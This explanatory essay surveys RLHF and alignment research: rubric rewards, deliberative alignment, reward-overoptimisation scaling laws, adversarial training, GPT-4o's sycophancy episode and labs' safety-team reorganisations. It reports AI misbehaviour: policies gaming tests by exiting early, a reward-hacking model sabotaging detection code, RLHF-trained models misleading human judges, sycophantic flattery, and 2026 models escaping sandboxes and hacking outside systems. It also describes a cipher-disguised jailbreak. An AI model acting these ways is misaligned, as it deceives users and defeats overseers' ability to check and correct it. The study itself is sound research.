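Checking only the final answer can miss errors even in mathematics, because faulty reasoning can reach the right number. In programming, a policy can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. People also have to supply the problems, reference answers and tests. Most of InstructGPT's users had asked for writing or ideas, which have no reference answer to check against.

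### Rubrics for open-ended work

Rubrics make some of those tasks checkable by listing what a good answer should contain, much as Sparrow's rules listed what a good reply should avoid. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and each one met adds or subtracts points. Developers can use the same kind of score as a reward.

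Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the person to get emergency help, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −6 for recommending a prescription drug. An answer that tells them to get help but also recommends a drug scores (10 − 6)/15, or 0.27. An answer that only asks how long the pain has lasted scores 5/15, or 0.33. Training on this rubric would favour the second answer, which is surely not what its author wanted. The points express a judgement about how serious each fault is, and a policy trained on them will follow that judgement closely even if nobody thought it through.

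Rubrics do seem to help. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models on questions in medicine and science and got better results from rubrics than from a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. They had a model write the rubrics from reference answers. This saves experts' time, but a rubric may miss any important point that the reference answer leaves out.

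### Models that reason about written policies

Constitutional AI trained the final model on the results of applying the principles, but did not train it to consult them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in December 2024, trains the model to reason about the rules before it answers. OpenAI first gives a model a prompt with the relevant safety policy, and the model writes its reasoning and then an answer. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones, removes the policy from their prompts, and fine-tunes the model on them so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them.

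In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the judge model supplies the reward on safety prompts. OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from the judge at this stage to avoid training the model to write reasoning that only looks good. In one example from the paper, a user disguises a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes the request, works out which policy applies and refuses. OpenAI reported that its o1 models resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The method needs no human-written answers, but it needs policies clear enough for a model to apply.

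OpenAI also publishes a broader statement of intended behaviour, the Model Spec, first issued in 2024. It contains a few hard rules and many defaults. A user can't override the rule against helping to build a bomb, but someone who asks for a humorous insult should generally get one, despite the default against abuse. In one of the document's borderline examples, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

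OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) considers whether a sufficiently capable model could work out how to behave from just an instruction to be helpful and safe. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics. For example, the Model Spec once advised models to show their working on hard calculations, which they now learn to do through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI argues that intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs between values to make, and that people can't debate these trade-offs if the model is left to make them all. This is a persuasive argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff, who approve the final text, are the right people to decide the trade-offs.

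Anthropic has moved towards longer explanations in the constitution for its model, Claude. It rewrote the document partly because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The version published in January 2026 runs to 84 pages and gives reasons for the values it describes. It still contains some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and to rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

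OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, and says it describes what the company wants, not how it trains for it. Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. There is some evidence that training on such a text can make a model retain much of it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. Claude's ability to reproduce the document does not show that it follows it, however.

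OpenAI says that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the spec or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this but does not solve it.

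### What people still judge

Human comparisons remain important for testing finished models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, expert reviewers preferred o3-pro, released in June 2025, to the cheaper o3 in every category tested, including science, programming and help with writing. OpenAI published this result alongside scores on mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI presents the comparisons as an evaluation, so they don't show how much it still trains on such judgements.

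Comparisons can also test the written rules. In 2025 OpenAI's collective alignment project asked about a thousand people in various countries to rank answers to contentious prompts, then looked for places where their rankings conflicted with the Model Spec. OpenAI used this input in its September 2025 revision of the Spec. The participants were a much broader group than the about 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, though a thousand people can't represent everyone who uses ChatGPT.

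AI judges need checking as well, because they learn from human text and often from human ratings. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Judges have improved since then, yet DeepSeek still had each pair of answers judged several times in random order when it built R1's reward model. Shuffling corrects for a bias toward whichever answer comes first, but not for factual errors or a bias toward long answers, which a judge may share with the model it is judging, especially if one company trained both on similar data.

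AI feedback has replaced human feedback in many individual comparisons but not in the standards behind them, though models now help write those standards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, and at Scale AI a model wrote the rubrics. People at these companies still decide whether to adopt the text, but they may not notice what a model left out.

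A labeller comparing replies can dislike one for a reason that nobody has thought to put in a rubric, an advantage that is hard to reproduce with written principles. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in response to users' complaints about its tone and the flow of conversation, problems that it said don't always show up in benchmarks. Less than two weeks later it updated the model again to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

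## Studying how learned rewards fail

Reward models, rubrics and AI judges only approximate what people want, so a policy can raise its score on any of them without getting better at the task. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020 while trying to get good summaries. In 2022, researchers began to study such failures for their own sake, measuring when they start and sometimes causing them on purpose.

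Christiano wanted more research on how learned rewards fail. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that studying RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Apart from helping people judge difficult answers, he was most interested in robustness when failures are very damaging, or so rare that the training data may not contain any. He also wanted researchers to study models that seem to "know" the true answer, or what their users want, and do something else, and to build small, controlled examples of the most dangerous failures, such as an agent that turns against its overseers because doing so earns more reward.

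### How far a policy can safely go

Measuring overoptimisation takes a great many human judgements, because people have to rate outputs from many stages of training and the differences are often small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to check whether the outputs had improved.

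They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. When they used reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores zero, and one unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The number α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how quickly the smaller reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

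The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, which shrinks as d grows and reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1. The gold score therefore peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

where it equals β times d. It is back to zero at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, and any policy beyond that point is worse than the model it started from.

As a made-up example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90, where d = 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.16, the peak rises to 1.34 and moves out to a KL divergence of about 70. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, while α stayed almost the same, so they could predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

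They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The gold score then followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula after testing n only up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be too large, or needlessly small, for the other.

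Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores length highly, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length makes them worse. Random errors in the reward model wouldn't be enough to make the gold score fall. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in score is real, so the true reward would still rise, but more slowly than the score.

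In their experiments, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The KL penalty, the standard remedy, didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

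Fresh comparisons look more promising. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 2.14. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The prediction can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the gain would also be unlimited. But it helps explain why Anthropic got better results when it kept collecting comparisons from its newest models.

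In *Scaling Laws*, Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment can't detect labellers' own mistakes, such as rewarding copied sentences in 2019, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition. The policies they studied weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They thought that future systems might do so, and that their formulas might then no longer hold.

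Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that learn directly from comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for length didn't stop quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

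Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved with more, but they had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

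√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes, for simplicity, that the true rewards of possible outputs follow a bell curve. The best of N random draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, no method of using them can do better, on average, than picking the best of those outputs. Moving further from the starting model can't make up for information missing from the comparisons, so the allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of M.

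Under this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 22%, and doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, their theory assumes that developers choose which outputs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards. Collecting comparisons in new rounds breaks that assumption, because each new policy reflects what people preferred in the last round. The formula is therefore a better guide for a fixed dataset than for one that a company keeps adding to.

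### Failures too rare to see

A model can do very well on average and still fail disastrously on a few outputs. Suppose people can check 50,000 outputs during training and users will later see 100 million. A failure that happens once in a million outputs will probably not appear among those checked, but users will see it about a hundred times. More accurate labels wouldn't help, because the labellers never see the failure.

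Redwood Research, an AI alignment nonprofit, began working on this problem in 2021 at Christiano's suggestion. It described the project as something like OpenAI's work on summaries, but aimed at the worst case instead of the average. Daniel Ziegler, who had led OpenAI's 2019 experiments on text, led the research.

A language model had to continue a piece of fan fiction by one sentence without describing a new injury, and a classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to describe one. The researchers had to decide whether damage to vampires, skeletons and the Terminator counted as injury. Injuries stood in for a catastrophe that must never happen, such as an AI system seizing control. The researchers chose injuries because only people could reliably recognise them, which prevented the researchers from cheating by calling an automatic checker millions of times.

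In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) looked for the classifier's mistakes and trained it on them, a method called adversarial training. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. The team then built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of how likely an injury was. Contractors could swap words one at a time, checking that the text still described an injury, until the classifier missed it.

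Adversarial training made the classifier's failures harder to find. The average time contractors needed to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The filter rejected anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. This removed a quarter of harmless sentences, but people still liked the remaining ones about as much as unfiltered text. Fiction can tolerate such a strict filter because a story can continue in many equally good ways. The same strictness might do more damage when only a few answers are right.

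On ordinary text, however, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 fresh examples, labellers found 2,447 injuries, of which the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two afterwards. So few misses can't show whether one version is slightly safer than the other, which is a general difficulty with measuring rare failures. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were a little disappointing, because the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines).

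A few months after the paper, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* went further and said the original announcement had been too positive. One of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

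The team partly blamed the incentives it gave contractors. It had asked them to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the contractors' style, which would make it look more robust against them without making it safer elsewhere. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, and thought frequent updates would have forced them to find new tricks.

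Redwood also decided that it had chosen the wrong kind of failure. A small classifier can miss an injury because it can't interpret the sentence, and a bigger model would fix that without teaching researchers much about alignment. By contrast, a system capable of hacking its own data centre should in principle also be capable of not doing so. The team itself said the project is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general. The project is stronger evidence that a rising score against known attacks can mislead testers.

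### Convincing wrong answers

Gao and colleagues couldn't study what happens when the judges are wrong, because their judge was right by definition. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Ordinary RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

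Nobody had trained the model to mislead. When answering questions about the passages, it learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote. More time would presumably have helped the judges, but labellers in real training usually work under time limits too.

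The researchers also tried probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Earlier work had used probes to detect models deliberately trained to deceive, but here they worked poorly. One possible reason is that this model didn't represent its answers as false. If so, methods for extracting hidden knowledge would not fix the failure, because the model would have no hidden knowledge that its answers were false.

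### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, and under OpenAI's Model Spec, models were supposed to avoid it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted it to have.

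The fullest account of such a failure is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company was training its models on several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety, following the Model Spec and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

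A small change in the weight given to users' feedback can be enough to make training favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.8 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' feedback is 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' reward counts 0.4 times as much as the main reward, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.16. At 0.6 times, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.34 to 1.30, and training will keep making it more likely.

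OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although some of its staff were researching related problems.

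The trial with users was a poor check for this failure because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model trained to get approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. OpenAI would have needed a measure that flattery couldn't improve, such as whether the model told users about mistakes in their plans. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, but people can be satisfied for a long time with advice that is bad for them.

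OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned to let volunteers try some models before everyone else.

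OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of its changes, so the role of the thumbs data is the company's best guess. The hidden instructions may also have contributed. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained the versions from before and after the rollback, and picked out differences that could have encouraged flattery.

### When cheating spreads

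Reward hacking can also affect behaviour that nobody rewarded. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to cheating. One cheat was to make a program exit early with a success code, so the tests appeared to pass.

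Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. Standard RLHF on chat prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent, so a company that tested it only in chat could have concluded that the training had worked.

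Changing the prompt worked much better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Their explanation is that pretraining links cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, and that permission breaks the link. Because the cheating continues, developers still have to fix the tests if they want programs that work.

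This is close to the controlled example of danger that Christiano had asked for. The training tasks were real, but the researchers had chosen ones that allowed cheating and had told the model how to cheat, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal training. The reward came from an automated test, with no human judgement. Replacing labellers with checkable rewards can therefore avoid persuasive wrong answers but still produce a model that behaves badly elsewhere.

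### What better practice can fix

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the known problems with RLHF into two groups. They call a problem tractable if better practice could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. The table gives some of their examples.

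| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Labellers make careless mistakes, hold harmful biases or can't see everything relevant | People can't judge very difficult work well, and outputs can mislead them |
| Reward model | Checking a reward model is difficult and expensive | It can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, and one reward can't represent a diverse society |
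| Policy | Hostile inputs can exploit it, and its outputs become less varied | It can behave badly in use even if every reward in training was correct |

A robotic hand trained by RLHF is an example of a tractable problem. It was supposed to grasp an object, but labellers saw only a flat image, so it learned to place itself between the object and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping it. A second camera might well have fixed that. By contrast, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time, a problem with no such simple fix.

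Comparisons can also hide how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of answer that is always worth 1 to a labeller, and another that is worth 10 in 40% of cases but looks worthless in the rest because the labeller overlooks its value. The labeller prefers the first kind 60% of the time, so training favours it, although the second is worth at least 4 on average. Asking labellers to score each answer would reveal the difference, but OpenAI's researchers found in 2019 that people score inconsistently.

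The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two groups is not sharp. Sycophancy appears in both, once as pandering to labellers' biases and once as a way of misleading them. The GPT-4o episode also fits both, because OpenAI could remove one bad reward within days, but any reward based on approval will still favour flattery that people enjoy or fail to notice. Tractable problems can also be hard. The paper classes hostile inputs as tractable, but Redwood had already spent months on a simple version of that problem without solving it.

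The paper lists reward hacking as fundamental, and the curves support this, since larger reward models and more data move the peak further out without removing it. But a peak that is far enough away may not matter in practice, and developers can stop before they reach it if they have some independent way to tell where it is. Finding an independent way is difficult. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they approve of the results, so if the problem lies in people's approval, the test has the same flaw.

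They advise using several safety measures that fail in different ways, and requiring companies to disclose how they train their models. Christiano would agree that plain RLHF is not enough. He has thought since 2015 that simple versions might not work, because consequences are hard to judge and a treacherous system could act too quickly for anyone to correct it. But he expected many of the solutions to keep the same structure, with a model learning from costly evaluations by people who have better help. Whether such methods count as RLHF depends partly on how the term is defined, and calling RLHF's limitations "fundamental" is no reason to think these methods can't work.

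When defending his work on RLHF, he argued that people learn more about such failures by building the systems than by arguing in advance. He thought only evidence could settle whether deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, would emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify being 90% sure of it rather than 50%. He also argued that RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic cases of models misleading or overpowering their overseers, which researchers could then study.

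Much of the evidence since 2022 supports him. Nobody could have predicted from theory alone that policy size would make so little difference to where the peak falls, or that permission to cheat would reduce sabotage. This is a reason to build such systems, but researchers can study them without releasing them. Redwood's failure with the exploding eyes hurt nobody, while OpenAI discovered how flattering GPT-4o had become after putting it in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI replied, in effect, that some changes in tone only become clear in real use. A trial with volunteers would reveal some of these changes at a much smaller scale, provided the company doesn't use the volunteers' approval to decide whether the model is ready.

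## How laboratories have divided the work since 2021

OpenAI's research on problems like sycophancy had not produced a test that could have stopped the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. A laboratory can narrow this gap between research and products by putting its safety researchers in the group that trains the products, but they will then tend to work on the next release and on models that people can still mostly supervise. A separate team can study systems that don't exist yet, but its results may go unused. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have handled this differently, and OpenAI has rearranged its teams several times.

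### OpenAI's plan of 2022

Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described OpenAI's programme after InstructGPT in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They wanted to train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research.

Work on human feedback served customers directly. InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of feedback. Customers also taught the researchers things that benchmarks had not shown. For example, some found InstructGPT much less creative than the pretrained models, which surprised OpenAI.

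OpenAI relied mainly on recursive reward modelling for evaluation. Its models for summarising books, browsing the web and writing critiques were part of this effort. With critiques, people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average, and critiques still helped when summaries were deliberately written to look plausible but be wrong. OpenAI was also assembling programming tasks that people could not evaluate reliably on their own.

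Automating alignment research was the most ambitious part of OpenAI's plan. Nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and OpenAI thought that finding one would be very difficult. It decided instead to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. That system would then help to align its successors, while human researchers gradually moved from doing the research to reviewing it.

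OpenAI's plan to have an AI system do alignment research only works if reviewing such research is much easier than producing it, as OpenAI believed. The company also expected that the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general system. Language models seemed suitable because they had been trained on so much text about human values and did not pursue goals of their own.

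The point about goals is weaker now that companies train language models as agents. The claim about reviewing is also doubtful, because much alignment research can't be tested the way people can check a benchmark score or rerun a program. For example, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the 2020 work on summaries was relevant to real problems, but disagreed about whether the team's approach could succeed. An automated researcher would produce far more results that people could disagree about in this way.

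OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in its plan. AI assistants might amplify their own small biases when they help people evaluate. OpenAI also said it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability. Even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless it was already aligned. If so, the plan would offer little help.

Critics also objected that a company relying on automated researchers has to hold back more powerful systems until those researchers have finished. It therefore needs managers who are willing to wait, and either a large lead over its competitors or an alignment method that adds little time or expense.

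By 2026 OpenAI was using models for some safety work. Agents looked for flaws in its training environments, automated investigators examined warnings about other models, and groups of its strongest models tried to break out of its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which it trains and tests AI. These jobs suit the plan unusually well because people can check many of the results, such as whether a model reached the internet from a sandbox, without having to judge the model's argument.

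### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence. The first step was to find a way to train it on tasks that people could not evaluate, which was the purpose of the weak-to-strong experiments. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour in the resulting model and stress-test the whole process.

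OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. That amount was fixed, so the team's share would shrink as the company acquired more. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in mid-2023 and doubled its total every year, the team's 20 units would be 2.5% of the company's 800 by mid-2026.

Two other OpenAI groups worked on nearer-term problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. The company added a fourth in 2024.

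| Group | Remit | Leaders | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Very powerful AI that may exist in the future | Leike and Sutskever | Ended in 2024 |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from unreleased models | Aleksander Madry at first | OpenAI disputes a report that it broke up the team in July 2026 |
| Safety systems | Products such as GPT-4 | Johannes Heidecke until July 2026, then Saachi Jain | Placed under a vice-president for research and safety |
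| Mission alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Joshua Achiam | Disbanded in early 2026, when it had seven staff |

Superalignment had the longest horizon and the weakest connection to products, and it lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. Press reports citing unnamed sources claimed that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20%. OpenAI had not said how it would spread that amount over the four years, so a low allocation in the first year need not have broken the promise, though it would still have left Leike without the means to do the work.

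The team worked on a separate subject but depended on the company's leaders for computers and permission to publish. A team that can't publish unwelcome results has little independence, even if its research is far from the products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. This is the account of one critical former employee, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

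### How OpenAI merged safety with research

In 2025 OpenAI began to bring safety and product research closer together. In *Leadership updates* (2025), the company made Mark Chen, its chief research officer, responsible for advances in both capability and safety. That September, it moved its model behaviour team, about 14 researchers who shaped the personality of its models, into the larger post-training group, which fine-tuned ChatGPT.

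The name of OpenAI's mission alignment team is misleading, because the team's job was to promote the company's aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 is therefore poor evidence that it was doing less technical alignment research.

In July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Glaese had been first author on DeepMind's Sparrow paper. Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

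A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and moved senior members to other groups. A spokesperson denied the report in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it had already spread preparedness work across several teams, so specialists could keep doing the work without forming a single unit. The spokesperson's answer doesn't show how much of that work any one person still coordinated.

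Several people who knew the old system had also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, among the departures. It also cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when those models were escaping their sandboxes and hacking outside systems. Even if integration improves safety in the end, the reorganisation was badly timed, because researchers were still working out whom they reported to during the July incidents.

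### Google DeepMind's two teams

In 2022, DeepMind's Alignment team looked for new approaches, while its Scalable Alignment team, led by Irving, tried to make the most promising ones work on the strongest models available.

Researchers on the Alignment team had a lot of freedom. To start a project, they had to persuade their manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and find enough colleagues to join. They studied how networks suddenly learn to generalise, built examples of models that learn the wrong goal, and compared arguments about how hard alignment would be. Most of their projects needed only small models, so they could move quickly, but they mostly had to judge from abstract arguments whether an idea would work at a larger scale.

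Scalable Alignment ran fewer, larger projects. It planned to help people supervise models, make models' explanations match their real reasoning, and search for failures that don't occur in normal use. The team thought each of these would fail alone. Suppose a model recommends a medicine and people use debate to check its case. They may approve a rationalisation if the model's explanation isn't the real reason for the recommendation. An explanation that does match the model's reasoning may be far too long for anyone to read without help. And a model that reasons well about common illnesses may still fail on a rare one that nobody has tested it on.

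The team worked closely with DeepMind's pretraining and language groups and with its ethics and governance staff. It also advertised for cognitive scientists to design experiments with people. Irving had recommended hiring social scientists in 2019, when he was at OpenAI, and at DeepMind he could hire them for his own team.

Neither team was responsible for a product like ChatGPT. This changed as Google built its products around Gemini. By 2024 Google DeepMind had one team for long-term research on AGI safety and alignment and another for the safety training of current Gemini models, both in an organisation led by Anca Dragan. Sharing a leader should make it easier to pass results on, but it also means that Dragan has to choose between the teams when both need staff or computing power.

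### Anthropic and the researchers from OpenAI

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, which had made up most of Superalignment's programme. Schulman followed in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024), but he left after about six months.

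Anthropic's alignment researchers have used material from the company's product training. Their 2025 study of reward hacking investigated a long-term danger but depended on access to Anthropic's current training, from which it took programming tasks. Outsiders could build similar tasks, but they could not know whether the weaknesses matched those in a commercial system.

The companies also set different goals for their training teams. Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI puts more weight on corrigibility, meaning that a model defers to people, while Anthropic wants its model to understand for itself what good behaviour is. He knew less about Google DeepMind's approach. A researcher at one of these companies can learn in detail how well its approach works, but sees much less of the results of the alternative.

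### Research outside the companies

After leaving Google DeepMind, Irving became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, whose staff test companies' models before release, among other work. He then co-founded Resolution.

Irving describes alignment research as an attempt to "buy the future", meaning to get evidence now about systems that don't yet exist. Companies do this by experimenting on their newest models, which are the closest available systems to superintelligence but still come before the change he expects. Researchers can also design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to meet later, or describe the future system mathematically, and Resolution plans to do both.

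Irving wants to write down a model of an AI system with many superhuman rules of thumb, then prove that a scalable oversight method works on it. He says nobody can do this for any current method. If Resolution succeeded, it could tell companies that one algorithm gets past a particular obstacle and another does not. The companies would still have to adapt the algorithm to their own systems, because Resolution can't see large parts of how they train their models.

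Resolution can therefore work on a problem that will not matter for years, and no product team can reassign its staff. But it can't require a company to use its results. The AI Security Institute has the standing of a government body, but it tests models that already exist, after developers have made many of the decisions that shaped them.

### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI's 2023 rules mainly governed model releases. The Preparedness team rated each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical, and sent a monthly report to an internal advisory group. Executives decided whether to release the model, and the board could reverse their decisions. Under the original rules, OpenAI would release only models rated low or medium.

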